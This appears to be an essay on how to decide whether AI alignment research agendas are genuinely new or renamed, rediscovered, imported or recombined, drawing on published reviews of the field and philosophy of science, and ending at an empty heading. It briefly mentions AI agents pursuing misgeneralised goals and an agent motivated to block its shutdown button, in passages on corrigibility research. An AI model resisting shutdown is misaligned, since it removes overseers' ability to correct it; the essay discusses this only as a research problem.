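# Criteria for counting an alignment agenda as new rather than renamed, rediscovered or imported

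## What an alignment agenda is, and two opposite counts of the new ones

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem arises because engineers train modern systems instead of writing goals into them line by line. An algorithm adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well, but a system can score well for reasons its makers never had in mind. Thomas and Eli (2022), in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, describe a small example from David Krueger's laboratory at the University of Cambridge. Researchers there trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, and the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the top right corner.

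Definitions of the target vary. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a survey that links to more than 300 articles, uses "intent alignment" for a system that is always trying to do what people want. Such a system may still make mistakes, but the survey defends this narrower target on the grounds that no human avoids every mistake either. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* requires more than good intentions. One of its conditions is that people can get a significant part of the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, from superintelligent agents. Most of the worry concerns systems of that kind. According to the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, people in the field broadly agreed that nothing obliges a superhuman agent to treat people well, just as nothing obliges people to treat gorillas well. They concluded that there ought to be a good technical reason to expect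 good treatment, and that nobody had one.

### Agendas, and the theory-driven kind

An alignment agenda is a stated programme of work on making AI systems do what people intend, with a problem, an approach and people pursuing it. Thomas and Eli's summary table has columns for much the same three parts: problem, approach and scale. A paper is smaller than an agenda. The cheese experiment, for example, is a finding that several agendas could use. A problem alone is not an agenda either, since three entries in that table have deception by AI systems as a focus and each approaches it differently. "Provably beneficial" AI would be a slogan if nobody had said how to achieve it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley has an agenda because it proposes a method, a cooperative game in which human and machine both try to maximise the human's reward but only the human knows what that reward is.

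The number of people working on an approach does not determine whether it counts as an agenda. In his *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (November 2023), Gavin, of the research organisation Arb, guessed that about a thousand people worked full-time on nudging language models towards good outputs with human feedback and similar methods. He labelled this "not really an agenda, but part of agendas", though the same review gave an entry to work that had only one person on it.

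A theory-driven agenda proceeds mainly by definitions, models and proofs, with experiments in a supporting role. A clear example is Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which, as Thomas and Eli explain it, starts from the idea that anyone who could not solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about it. In chess, minimax, the rule of choosing the move whose worst outcome is least bad, showed how a machine could play perfectly in principle. No machine could follow the rule to the end of the game, but programmers could then look for approximations that needed less computation. For alignment, the corresponding first step is to define a general setting for a learning agent and prove a bound on its regret, the gap between what the agent earns and what the best available policy would have earned.

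A real agent is part of the world it has to model, and no agent can hold a complete model of itself. Standard proofs about learning assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true state of the world, but here they cannot. Infra-Bayesianism therefore uses imprecise probabilities, which let an agent make definite claims about part of the world and stay vague about the rest. Up to this point, nobody has trained a model or run a test.

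Thomas and Eli also cover a contrasting example, the adversarial training project at Redwood Research. Redwood's researchers trained a language model to continue stories without anyone in them getting hurt and tried to make failures extremely rare. The project is experimental work with a theoretical motive. The line between the two kinds is less clear than these two examples suggest. "Conceptual", the word Thomas and Eli use for one end of their scale, is also broader than "theory-driven", because much conceptual work is argued in prose without models or proofs.

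### No new agendas, or nothing but new ones

Alignment gained many new research groups in the early 2020s, but people disagree about whether it gained new agendas. In an online argument in or shortly after late September 2022, a sceptic said that the new groups had basically no new agendas. The sceptic argued that nearly everything on the current list of agendas was at least five years old, though some of it had changed form. The sceptic's example was eliciting latent knowledge, a programme for getting an AI system to report what it knows. The sceptic considered this the same agenda that its originator, Paul Christiano, had been pursuing five years earlier under the heading of scalable oversight (helping people supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check). The rest of the new activity looked to the sceptic like attempts on near-term problems, in the hope of learning something about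 long-term ones, and many varieties of research into what goes on inside models.

The list was almost certainly the one by Thomas and Eli. Nine of the 24 entries in its table carry a founding, starting or announcement date in 2021 or 2022, but most of these dates record when a group started. For example, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano worked on eliciting latent knowledge, started in April 2021, but that doesn't show how old the idea is. The table therefore supports the half of the claim that concerns groups, but doesn't settle whether their agendas are new. To show that none of them are, the sceptic has to say which older line of work each group continues, and eliciting latent knowledge was the only case argued by name.

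By then the argument had also changed from a complaint that *promising* new agendas had become rarer over the previous five years to a claim about new agendas of any sort. Someone who decides that alignment is harder than they used to think will find fewer proposals promising, even if proposals arrive at the same rate as before.

A year later Gavin gave what reads like the opposite verdict. People had warned him when he entered the field that it had no settled paradigm, and he now agreed: "in the intervening 5 years, the live agendas have changed completely." He added in a footnote that this holds "unless you zoom out so far that you reach vague stuff like 'ontology identification'". Ontology identification is the problem of working out how an AI system represents the world, so that people can find the things they care about in that representation. Gavin expected somewhat less turnover by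 2028, with a couple of the 2023 agendas surviving.

Gavin's footnote put two agendas under the heading of ontology identification: the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work, including eliciting latent knowledge, and natural abstractions, John Wentworth's attempt to test whether many different minds end up using similar concepts because of how the world is structured. These are two programmes of work, with different people, methods and theories of how the work would help, but they share one underlying problem, which may be an old one. Every agenda on a list can therefore be new even if none of the headings are. The sceptic of 2022 was counting something close to headings, while Gavin was counting individual agendas in his main text, so they need not disagree on any facts about the field.

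The two counts are compatible, but either could still be wrong as stated. Gavin's "completely" is too strong even at his own level of detail. In his review, he describes people at Berkeley as "still looking at reward learning", calls recursive reward modelling "supposedly not dead", and sums up one collaboration between Anthropic and New York University as "debate 2.0". The *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* already includes debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, among the established techniques. Gavin's claim is also about which agendas are *live*, so an agenda that nobody worked on in 2018 and somebody took up again in 2023 would add to the turnover without being new.

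The sceptic's method has a different weakness, because its result depends mostly on which older family an agenda is filed under. The sceptic filed eliciting latent knowledge under scalable oversight, while Gavin filed it under ontology identification. Thomas and Eli wrote that a solution would be "a very strong form of interpretability", which would place it under interpretability, the study of what a trained model is computing inside. Each choice has some merit, and each gives the agenda a different ancestor and a different date. Gavin also remarked that scalable oversight is hard to separate cleanly from the more ambitious kind of interpretability, and that much of interpretability is incidentally aimed at ontology identification.

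There is also no natural level of detail at which to count agendas. Described broadly enough, every agenda is an attempt to make AI do what people intend, so nothing new has happened since somebody first stated the problem. A narrow enough description makes each new theorem a separate agenda. A count is meaningful only if the person counting decides, before looking at the cases, how much two pieces of work must share to be the same agenda.

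### What depends on the answer

The main practical question is whether a larger field produces more new ideas. *How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from 2026, guesses that the work is 10 to 20 per cent done and proposes to more than double the field's rate of growth. One argument for growth is that more people would explore more ideas, making it more likely that one of the agendas is correct. The counterargument is that newcomers need mentors and a community, which existing agendas supply, so they may join the same few programmes. Growth without new ideas would still help if one of the existing agendas is sound and only needs more people, but it would help very little if none of them is sound.

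People who accept that new agendas are scarce have suggested that norms of intellectual modesty might discourage newcomers from proposing their own, or that the first people into a field might be unusually able. Another suggestion is that joining an agenda may be easier than starting one, and the pioneers had none to join. Any of these could be true, but if the shortage comes from counting by broad headings, there may be nothing to explain.

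Whether an agenda is new also matters for funding. Thomas and Eli describe two organisations that set out to encourage new agendas in different ways. The Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) saw a few agendas running at scale, mainly interpretability and training from human feedback, and many more pursued by single researchers or teams of two or three. It offered engineers and other support to these smaller agendas. Refine, an incubator at the company Conjecture, looked for people with fresh ideas and hoped for "decorrelated" bets, which are unlikely to fail for the same reason. FAR's plan still makes sense if some of the smaller agendas turn out to be old, since an old idea that nobody has tried at scale may deserve a trial. Refine's plan depends more on the agendas being different. If two agendas with different names rest on the same assumption, they will both fail if that assumption is wrong,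 and a funder who backs both has spread the money less widely than it seems.

Researchers may also be redoing work they have not read. Gavin complained that the field "has nearly no ratchet" and that its members do not commonly know, among other things, what has been renamed. Thomas and Eli, for example, credited shard theory, an account of how training gives a system its values, with the point that a reward shapes a system without becoming the thing it pursues. They then added that commenters had told them the insight was not new, though they had found it clearer in its new form.

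The discussion under Gavin's review contains a less clear case. He had listed a "neglected result" by Koen Holtman on corrigibility, which means continuing to accept correction and shutdown. A reader worked through the mathematics and concluded that Holtman's solution was essentially one that Soares and colleagues had examined in 2015, which adds a correcting term to the agent's reward. The term makes the agent expect the same total reward whether or not someone presses the shutdown button, so it has no motive to press the button or block it. Holtman accepted some of this but disputed the rest, pointing to his added requirement that the agent preserve the physical means it needs to act after shutdown begins. Nobody could tell whether the neglected result was new or a small addition to an old one without reading both papers closely.

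### Why 2019 is left out

Comparisons of this kind need a cut-off. A post-2019 agenda is one first stated publicly on or after 1 January 2020. A pre-2019 root is a source that was public before 1 January 2019 and already states part of the agenda closely enough to pass whatever test is in use. Work from 2019 counts as neither, because researchers spent much of that year setting out and reworking ideas already in circulation, and a single cut-off within it would sort many cases by accident of publication. The *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* records that 2019 brought a much more detailed account of mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that itself pursues some goal, possibly the wrong one, and a common framework for two measures of an AI system's side effects, both developed in 2018. Counting such texts as roots could make an agenda from early 2020 lose its claim to novelty to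 its own first draft, while counting them as new would let a tidier statement of a 2018 idea pass as a new agenda. Excluding 2019 slightly favours finding new agendas, because one that takes its central idea from a 2019 paper with no earlier source will look more original than it is.

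## How to tell renaming, reframing, rediscovery, importation and recombination apart

A cut-off date determines which sources are old enough to count as roots, but not what the people behind a later agenda did with them, and "that isn't new" can mean several things. Renaming means knowingly putting new words on an existing idea and changing nothing else. Reframing means restating an older problem so that different questions, methods or tests follow. Rediscovery means reaching an existing idea without having taken it from the earlier source. Importation means knowingly taking an idea or tool from another discipline and applying it to alignment. Recombination means joining older parts that nobody had joined before.

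The differences matter in practice. An imported idea, for example, may be new to alignment and have decades of testing behind it elsewhere.

### Five questions, in order

A natural first step is to check whether an earlier source contains the same idea, because people are fairly good at spotting similarities. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) draws on earlier studies in which experts could often recognise two ideas as similar but struggled to say what makes an idea novel. Partial overlaps, which the sociologist Robert Merton called anticipations, need a separate test.

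If an idea has an earlier source, the next question is whether the authors took it from there. If they didn't, they rediscovered it, whatever field the source was in. People who rediscover an idea usually give it a new name because they don't know it already has one. A new name for an old idea is therefore poor evidence of renaming, a label that applies only when the authors got the idea from the older source.

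An idea knowingly borrowed from another discipline is an importation. An idea borrowed from within alignment is a reframing if it would lead anyone to do something differently, such as ask another question or run another experiment, and a renaming if it would not. Much alignment research is also machine learning, so the boundary of the field can be unclear, and it is safer to record the source itself than to write "outside".

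These questions apply to one piece of an agenda at a time. If all the pieces turn out to be old, we still need to check whether anyone had already combined them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes a well-known case from medicine. In 1986 Don Swanson connected separate bodies of literature on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers and toes. His hypothesis was new because, although all the pieces were in print, nobody had published anything that directly linked fish oil to the syndrome.

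The last step is to identify the remainder, meaning what an agenda still contributes after we credit every earlier source. It may be a method, even when the results are already known. King also describes BACON, a 1980s program that searched numerical data for equations and arrived at forms of well-known scientific laws. King valued the project because it broke part of scientific discovery into explicit steps that a machine could perform.

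| Does an earlier source contain it? | Did the authors take it from there? | Where did the source lie? | What can remain? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Alignment | Nothing but the words | Renaming |
| Yes | Yes | Alignment | New questions, methods or tests | Reframing |
| Yes | No | Either | Whatever goes beyond the earlier source | Rediscovery |
| Yes | Yes, knowingly | Another discipline | The work of adapting it to alignment | Importation |
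| Only its parts, which nobody had joined | Either | Either | The joining, and what the parts do together | Recombination |
| No, and not its parts either | – | – | All of it | No older source found |

The label in the bottom row is always provisional, because a longer search may find a precedent. Sometimes nobody can tell whether the authors borrowed an idea, because they may have heard it in a talk and forgotten where it came from. In such cases it is better to keep two possible labels, such as renaming and rediscovery, than to guess.

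The parts of one agenda often get different labels, so a single label for the whole would leave some out. The Berkeley programme on provably beneficial AI, which began before 2020, has parts that fit three labels. Its problem, getting a machine to pursue what people want, was already familiar. Stating that problem as a cooperative game is a reframing, because it raises questions that the older wording did not, such as how the human should act to teach the machine. The game theory is an import, because economists had long used it for other purposes. Recombination is probably the best word for how the programme uses inverse reinforcement learning, an existing technique for inferring a reward from behaviour, inside a game where the human knows that the machine is learning.

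### Tai's model

A case from diabetes research shows how to apply the questions to a single idea. In a glucose tolerance test, a patient drinks a sugar solution and gives blood samples over the next few hours. The area under the curve of these measurements summarises how much glucose was in the blood over that period. In 1994 Mary Tai, a nutrition researcher, published a paper in the journal *Diabetes Care* with a method for calculating this area, which she called "Tai's model".

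The method divides the area into strips, one for each gap between readings, and adds up their areas. If a reading of *a* at time *s* is followed by a reading of *b* at time *t*, the strip between them has the area (*t* − *s*) × (*a* + *b*)/2. Suppose the readings are 5, 8, 7 and 5 units at 0, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. The strips have areas of 195, 225 and 360, and the total is 780.

Students learn this method as the trapezoidal rule, and Babylonian astronomers used it to track Jupiter before 50 BCE, so an earlier source certainly contains it. Several readers wrote to the journal to point this out.

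If Tai's published reply is accurate, she rediscovered the trapezoid rule. She wrote that she needed an area under a curve in 1981, while working on her dissertation at Columbia University. By her account, she looked at several alternatives and then worked out the method in front of her statistical adviser, and "one does not have to consult the trapezoid rule to figure it out." Some doubt remains, because she didn't name the alternatives and the adviser may have helped. A participant in an online discussion of the paper also noticed that it credits one earlier formula to a 1966 geometry book, which has a chapter on areas and integrals. But the paper appeared thirteen years after her session with the adviser, so its references can't show what she had read in 1981.

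If she had knowingly taken the rule from a textbook, the label would be importation from mathematics. It would have been a modest import, because measuring the total area under a curve was not a new idea and her paper listed three existing formulas for it.

Baio (2014), in *Ground-breaking!?*, lists four advantages that Tai's paper claimed for the method, including precision and the ability to compare curves from different studies. The most promising is that it works with unequal gaps between readings, while the other formulas supposedly required equal ones. Baio answers that the trapezoidal rule already does all of this. The worked example supports him on unequal gaps, because its last strip is twice as wide as the others and needs no special treatment.

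Tai's paper therefore contains no new mathematics, but it did give her colleagues something they could use. By her account, researchers at an obesity research centre in New York were already calling the method "Tai's formula", could not cite unpublished work and asked her to publish. By March 2025 the paper had more than 500 citations, which shows that people found it useful but is not evidence that the mathematics was new.

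### Likeness and descent

Someone who compared only the two methods and their names would conclude that Tai had renamed the trapezoidal rule. The label changes because of the 1981 session, a fact about the idea's origin that can't be learned by comparing the two formulas.

David Hull's *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics* (1988) bases an account of scientific change on facts of this kind. It proposes treating systems of ideas as lineages, which descend from one another much as species do. A lineage persists through time, changed or unchanged, because something keeps copying it. The solar system has changed over time but is not a lineage, because nothing copied it. In science, people copy things such as problems, proposed solutions, beliefs about method and reports of data, and the copies travel through journals, books, computers and brains. Learning something directly from the world is not copying,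 although it can start a new series of copies. On this account, Tai started a lineage in 1981 and her colleagues continued it, while calculus textbooks carried a much older lineage with the same content.

Hull treats ideas as lineages, so whether two ideas are the same depends mainly on descent and less on how closely they resemble each other. *The evolution of scientific lineages*, a commentary on his theory, calls this consequence "rather unsettling". Hull also held that a research programme need not keep any particular tenet to remain the same programme. *Between Hull and a Hard Core* (2007) disputes this, arguing that programmes need a certain cohesiveness. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that descent alone would put contradictory theories under one name, and he asked for continuity of content as well.

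A reviewer can judge an agenda without settling this dispute, as long as they record likeness and descent separately. An agenda that resembles an earlier one but doesn't descend from it is a rediscovery. An agenda can also lose all resemblance to its ancestor if people revise it year after year until nothing of the first version is left. Likeness and descent can therefore suggest different ancestors for the same agenda. With eliciting latent knowledge, the sceptic of 2022 was at least partly making a claim about descent, while Gavin's grouping was based on likeness, so both can be correct.

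It is harder to show that one idea descends from another than to show that the two are alike. Citations are an obvious place to look, but scientists have a reason to leave some out. Hull points out that citing earlier work wins support for one's own but also makes it look less original. Leaving out a famous predecessor gains scientists little, because everybody who matters knows whose idea it was. An obscure predecessor is easier to leave out, so a missing citation to a little-read post is weak evidence that the writers hadn't read it. A long gap between two versions of an idea doesn't rule out descent either, because an idea can lie unused in print for generations until somebody comes across it and starts a new series.

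Shared details can be better evidence of borrowing if they are arbitrary. Hull notes that nearly all living things use the same genetic code, although many others were possible, and that biologists infer from this that life on Earth had a single origin. Other features of DNA follow from its chemistry and would be there in any case. The match between Tai's method and the trapezoidal rule is almost no evidence of borrowing, since anyone who joins the readings with straight lines and adds up the area under them will get the same formula. An arbitrary piece of notation or a mistake shared by two alignment papers would be much stronger evidence.

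### New to whom

Tai's method was new to Tai, a kind of novelty that the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004) names in *Creativity in a Nutshell*. She defines a creative idea as new, surprising and valuable, and distinguishes two meanings of "new". An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative, or H-creative, if as far as anyone knows nobody had it before. In her example, a girl of twelve who has never read *Macbeth* compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden would call the girl creative even though Shakespeare said it first, unless an adult had been steering the conversation and had already supplied some of the key ideas. This exception matters for research too, because a researcher can get part of an idea from a hint in conversation, which leaves no citation.

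A claim that alignment has gained new agendas concerns historical novelty. Psychological novelty may still interest a funder choosing people, because someone who worked out a good idea alone may well work out another, and that one may have no predecessor.

Boden's two meanings leave out a case that is common in alignment. An imported tool is old in history and familiar to the person who brings it in, but new to everyone else in the field. It is neither P-creative nor H-creative, however useful it is. Applying it may be creative in either sense, which is another reason to judge the tool separately from its application.

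Boden distinguishes three ways in which creative ideas come about. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. The ideas must have an intelligible connection, so a random combination doesn't count. In exploratory creativity, someone finds a new possibility that an existing style of thinking already allowed. Transformational creativity changes the style itself, so that people can think things that the old one made impossible.

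In Boden's terms, recombination is a form of combinational creativity, and so are imports that rest on an analogy. Most work inside an established agenda is exploration. A new theorem in an existing framework can be historically new without amounting to a new agenda, so the number of new results is a poor guide to the number of new agendas. An agenda with no older source counts as transformation, but so does a thorough reframing, because the point of a reframing is to make new questions possible. Boden allows for small transformations as well as large ones, so two people can agree about everything an agenda contains and still disagree about whether it is a transformation. She advises asking how creative an idea is and in which ways, instead of demanding a yes or no. That is good advice for describing agendas, but counting them requires a yes or no.

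### Whether a combination or an application counts

Most published typologies of novelty classify a theory or finding nobody had before as new. They differ on whether new combinations of old parts and new applications of old tools also qualify.

Guetzkow, Lamont and Mallard (2004), in *What Is Originality in the Humanities and the Social Sciences?*, have one of the broadest typologies of originality, because they based it on what reviewers said. They analysed 71 interviews with people who had judged applications in five fellowship competitions, and found 217 remarks that described work as original. The original element was the approach in 67 remarks, the theory in 40, the topic in 32, the data in 29, the method in 27, a neglected region or period in 13, and the results in 9. Sociologists of science had usually defined originality as new theories and new findings, which together account for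 less than a quarter of these remarks.

The reviewers often praised combinations as original. Of the 40 remarks about theory, 24 praised work that connected ideas or brought different literatures together, and only 5 praised a new theory. With the remarks about new connections, mixed methods and multiple sources, combinations account for 52 of all 217 remarks, nearly a quarter. Five remarks praised a new application of an existing theory, often one from another discipline. Eight praised an approach or method as new to its discipline though not new in general, the case Boden's two meanings leave out. The most frequent specific type, with 21 remarks, was a new question about a topic others had already studied, which is close to reframing.

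These numbers deserve some caution. The programme directors picked several reviewers for their openness to interdisciplinary work, which probably made them friendlier to combinations than most academics. The reviewers were mainly judging proposals, which have no results yet, and they could call a proposal original in an interview without searching the older literature. They also tended to regard originality as a sign of integrity and the lack of it as a moral failing, which may partly explain why authors take "renamed" as an insult.

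*What Types of Novelty Are Most Disruptive?* (Leahey, Lee and Funk, 2023) distinguishes only three types of novelty: new results, new theories and new methods. A combination or an application has to go under one of these. Leahey, Lee and Funk identified the type of novelty from essays that scientists had written about their own "Citation Classics", or heavily cited publications, and measured influence with citation records from the Web of Science. A work has a consolidating influence if it brings renewed attention to the ideas it builds on, and a disruptive one if later scholars overlook those ideas. New methods tended to be more disruptive and new theories less so, while new results had no robust effect either way.

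If researchers who adopt a new method stop citing what came before it, an agenda that introduces one may, within a few years, seem to have no predecessors, even when its origins are well documented. But the essays cover only famous successes, so the pattern may not hold for agendas that few people have taken up.

Ai, Steinberg and colleagues (2025) give combinations their own type, distinguishing "Mavericks", who combine distant concepts, from "Pioneers", who introduce new topics, and "Vanguards", who reinforce weak links between existing ones.

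The definitions that Schopf and Färber collected for their benchmark differ on the same point. One equates novelty with previously unknown knowledge, and another with distance from the existing literature. Others also include previously unobserved combinations, or known elements in a new context, and Schopf and Färber agree with these in their discussion. But on their scoring scale, which runs from 1 (every aspect of the idea exists in earlier work) to 5 (highly innovative), an idea that combines known approaches in a new way or applies them in a new context scores only 3, "somewhat novel", the same as an incremental update. A score of 4 requires something absent from existing work.

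The benchmark has 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. Of these, 436 scored 3, 403 scored 4 and 168 scored 5. The share of ideas that count as new falls from 73 per cent to 41 per cent if the minimum score is raised from 3 to 4.

Not all of the 436 are combinations or applications, though. The conference's reviewers rated each paper's novelty and significance on the conference's own scale. Schopf and Färber averaged the ratings, divided them into five bands and attached the descriptions afterwards. They also removed 2,875 of the original 6,410 papers because their ratings differed by more than one point, so the ideas that reviewers disagreed about most are missing.

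## Which agendas to judge, and how to divide each into parts

The share of agendas that count as new, such as 41 or 73 per cent, depends on which agendas are counted as well as on the rule for calling one new, so counting requires a list of agendas to judge. Alignment has no agreed list. The closest is the annual review that Gavin began in 2023. Its theory section had changed a great deal by 2025, partly because the research changed and partly because the reviewers sorted it differently.

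### From 18 theory entries to nine

Gavin listed 18 entries under theory in November 2023. A year later *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) listed 15, and *Theory*, a page of the 2025 review, lists nine. Over the same two years, the whole review grew from about 200 links to about 800, so the drop in entries doesn't show that half of alignment theory died out. *Methodology*, the page on how the 2025 reviewers worked, attributes the growth to searching harder and to a growing field.

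Six of the 18 entries left the theory section in 2024, but three of them had only moved to other sections. Two of these, Open Agency Architecture and provably safe systems, aim to let an AI system act only on plans that it can show to be safe. Gavin had hoped they would merge, and the 2024 reviewers put them into a single entry, Guaranteed safe AI, under the heading "Control the thing". The third, cognitive emulation, from the company Conjecture, went to a section on avoiding deep learning. The remaining three, each a project of one or two people, had no entry in 2024.

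Three additions brought the total back to 15, but one of them, "Alternatives to utility theory in alignment", was a set of "disparate papers" that the reviewers had noticed pointing in the same direction. It isn't an agenda in the sense used here unless somebody was pursuing that work as a programme.

The rules for inclusion changed too. In 2023 Gavin included any work he had heard of that at least one person had recently been doing. The 2024 reviewers also searched preprints and conference papers, though they still described their criterion as "vibes". For 2025 they collected more than 3,000 links, filtered them with a language model and sorted the rest by hand. They also tried having an AI system build the categories from the papers, but the results weren't very good, so people decided which agendas to split and which to merge.

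For judging novelty, the most important change is in how work is grouped into entries. *Methodology* allows grouping by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", and describes the 2025 agendas as "less charisma-based and more about solution type". In line with this, six of the 18 theory entries in 2023 had a group's name in their title, such as "ARC Theory" or "The ronin sharp left turn crew", while none of the nine in 2025 does.

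Whether an agenda is defined by its team or its subject can change how old it looks. The 2024 reviewers put "MIRI Agent Foundations", the work of a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in their "graveyard" of inactive agendas. In 2025 "Agent foundations" had its own theory entry with ten papers. The team had gone, but people elsewhere were still working on the subject.

Teams are usually younger than their subjects, so sorting by people makes a field look newer than sorting by type of solution. A heading's first appearance on a list is poor evidence that the idea is new. Five headings appeared under theory for the first time in 2025, and at least three of them cover older subjects. One was agent foundations, on which MIRI had published a research agenda in 2014, later adding "Agent Foundations" to its title. Another was tiling agents, the problem of preserving an agent's goals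 when it modifies itself or builds a successor, which MIRI researchers had named in 2013. A third covers corrigibility, which was already the subject of a paper in 2015.

### When the 18 entries began

The years below give the publication date of the earliest public text that sets out each programme. The group now working on a programme may have formed before or after that date.

| Entry in 2023, and its subject | First text | Under theory in 2024? | Under theory in 2025? |
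|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda: a mathematical theory of learning agents | 2018 | Yes | Yes |
| Open Agency Architecture: planning inside a formal model of the world | 2022 | No, merged | No |
| Provably safe systems: AI that must prove its actions safe | 2023 | No, merged | No |
| Cognitive emulation: AI that reasons as people do | 2023 | No, moved | No |
| Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI): a formal goal that the AI works out for itself | 2022 | Yes | No |
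| Causal foundations: causal models of agents | 2019 | Yes, renamed | No |
| Hierarchical agency: agents made up of smaller agents | 2022 | Yes | No |
| Sharp left turn crew: general properties of goal-directed minds | 2022 | No | No |
| Shard theory: values as a set of learned influences | 2022 | Yes, as its "descendents" | No |
| Boundaries: what separates an agent from its environment | 2022 | Yes | No |
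| Disempowerment formalism: a definition of losing power | 2023 | No | No |
| Performative prediction: forecasts that affect what they forecast | 2023 | No | No |
| Understanding optimisation: a measure of optimising power | 2008 | Yes | Within agent foundations |
| Behaviour alignment theory: proofs about, for example, power-seeking | 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| ARC Theory: getting at what a model knows | 2021 | Yes | As heuristic explanations |
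| Natural abstractions: whether different minds share concepts | 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR): preventing catastrophic conflict involving AI | 2019 | Yes | No |
| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL): game theory for AI systems | 2023 | Yes | No |

Thirteen of the 18 begin in 2020 or later, three in 2019 and two before that. Some of these dates are debatable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, proposed a measure of optimising power in 2008, but the recent work could equally be dated from a 2020 essay by Alex Flint, which would raise the count for 2020 or later to 14. Jan Kulveit, who leads the work on hierarchical agency, had written about minds made of several agents in December 2018, and dating that work from then would lower the count to 12.

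The cut-off also has some odd effects. CLR published its research agenda in December 2019, a few weeks too early to count as a post-2019 agenda.

A total of 13 out of 18 shows only that most of the programmes on this list are young, whatever the age of their ideas, and not that most of alignment theory is new. The list was also bound to lean towards recent programmes, because Gavin only included agendas that somebody had recently been working on, which left out older programmes that people had abandoned.

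### Lumping and splitting

Biologists call colleagues who recognise a few broad species "lumpers" and those who recognise many narrow ones "splitters". People who list research agendas also have to choose between broad and narrow categories, and that choice can change whether a piece of work counts as new.

Infra-Bayesianism, for example, has no entry of its own in any of the three reviews, because the reviewers treated it as part of Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Yet it makes up much of that agenda's recent work. Three of the four technical results that the 2024 reviewers listed for the agenda have "infra-Bayesian" in the title. Kosoy set out the agenda in July 2018, and she and a collaborator introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020. The infra-Bayesian work therefore began before the cut-off if we count it as part of the older agenda, but after the cut-off if we count it separately.

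Scott Garrabrant of MIRI introduced finite factored sets in 2021 as a mathematical framework for reasoning about time and cause. None of the three reviews gives them a theory entry either. A reader of the 2025 list would have to look for them under agent foundations, which is seven years older than they are.

Splitting or merging agendas changes the total less than these two cases suggest. If we separate infra-Bayesianism from its parent and divide ARC Theory into its two main lines of work, the total goes from 13 out of 18 to 15 out of 20. If we instead merge Open Agency Architecture with provably safe systems, it becomes 12 out of 17. All of these shares are between 70 and 75 per cent. The share changes much only if we count broader topics instead of agendas. Gavin grouped most of the theory entries under agency, corrigibility, ontology identification and cooperation. Researchers had published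 on all four topics before 2019, so none of them is new.

### When a changed programme is still the same one

A programme can also change so much over the years that it may no longer be the same one. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a rule for such cases in 1970. He held that a research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members have agreed not to give up, and a protective belt of further assumptions that they can adjust or replace when something goes wrong.

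In Newton's programme, the core was his three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When Uranus did not follow its predicted path, astronomers kept these laws and changed an assumption in the belt instead. They had assumed that they knew of all the planets, and revising this led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. The programme remained the same because its core had survived. Hull, by contrast, did not require any tenet to survive.

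Applying Lakatos's rule requires identifying an agenda's core, which alignment researchers seldom do. The core of the learning-theoretic agenda might be the plan to build a mathematical theory of learning agents and prove guarantees about them. Infra-Bayesianism is then a change in the protective belt, and the reviewers were right to count it as part of that agenda. But if the core includes the standard assumption that an agent's uncertainty is represented by precise probabilities, infra-Bayesianism drops part of the core and is a new programme. Both readings are defensible, and I don't see how to choose between them using Lakatos's rule.

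Other entries changed in different parts. The researchers behind causal foundations first used causal models to design environments in which an AI system has no incentive to defect. By 2024 they still used causal models, but the reviewers described the purpose more broadly, as understanding agents. The sharp left turn crew kept the same people but changed its question. It set out to describe the "sharp left turn", a feared moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly generalise much further than its alignment does, and ended up studying idealised goal-directed thinking in general.

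Shard theory is probably the hardest of these to place. The 2024 reviewers retitled it "(Descendents of) shard theory" and called it "now more of an empirical ML agenda". The outputs they listed include gradient routing, a training method that confines chosen capabilities to chosen parts of a network. Someone could use this method without believing anything shard theory claims about values, so it probably falls outside the agenda under Lakatos's rule, even though it belongs by descent.

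### The twelve agendas

Some of the twelve agendas compared in the following sections come from the theory sections of these lists, and the rest come from outside those sections. Five had their own theory entry in 2023: QACI, natural abstractions, boundaries, shard theory and Open Agency Architecture, which here includes the later work on Guaranteed safe AI. Two more, eliciting latent knowledge and heuristic arguments, shared the entry for ARC Theory. Work on heuristic arguments tries to formalise explanations of a neural network's behaviour that fall short of proof. Infra-Bayesianism was included in the learning-theoretic agenda.

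The remaining four were not under theory. Finite factored sets had no entry. Developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a model during training, was in the section on understanding existing models. Computational mechanics for interpretability, the study of what a system has to keep track of to predict the future, was added to that section in 2024. Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals, appeared in 2024 only as a cross-reference under Guaranteed safe AI.

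Each of these twelve agendas is here because it illustrates some comparison with earlier work well, so they are not a random sample. All of them began in 2020 or later, while a random draw from Gavin's 18 would include some that didn't. Agendas that can be traced to earlier work also make better illustrations, so they may be overrepresented here. Work that nobody has written up as a programme is missing, because it has no first text to compare with anything. The 2024 reviewers noted the same gap in their own list, which leaves out "anything which doesn't have a manifesto".

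Infra-Bayesianism has a separate entry from its parent agenda, ARC Theory has two entries, and Open Agency Architecture shares an entry with Guaranteed safe AI. The splits are useful because a single entry would hide the parts' different histories. The total of twelve depends on these choices, so it has no significance of its own.

### Problem, approach and machinery

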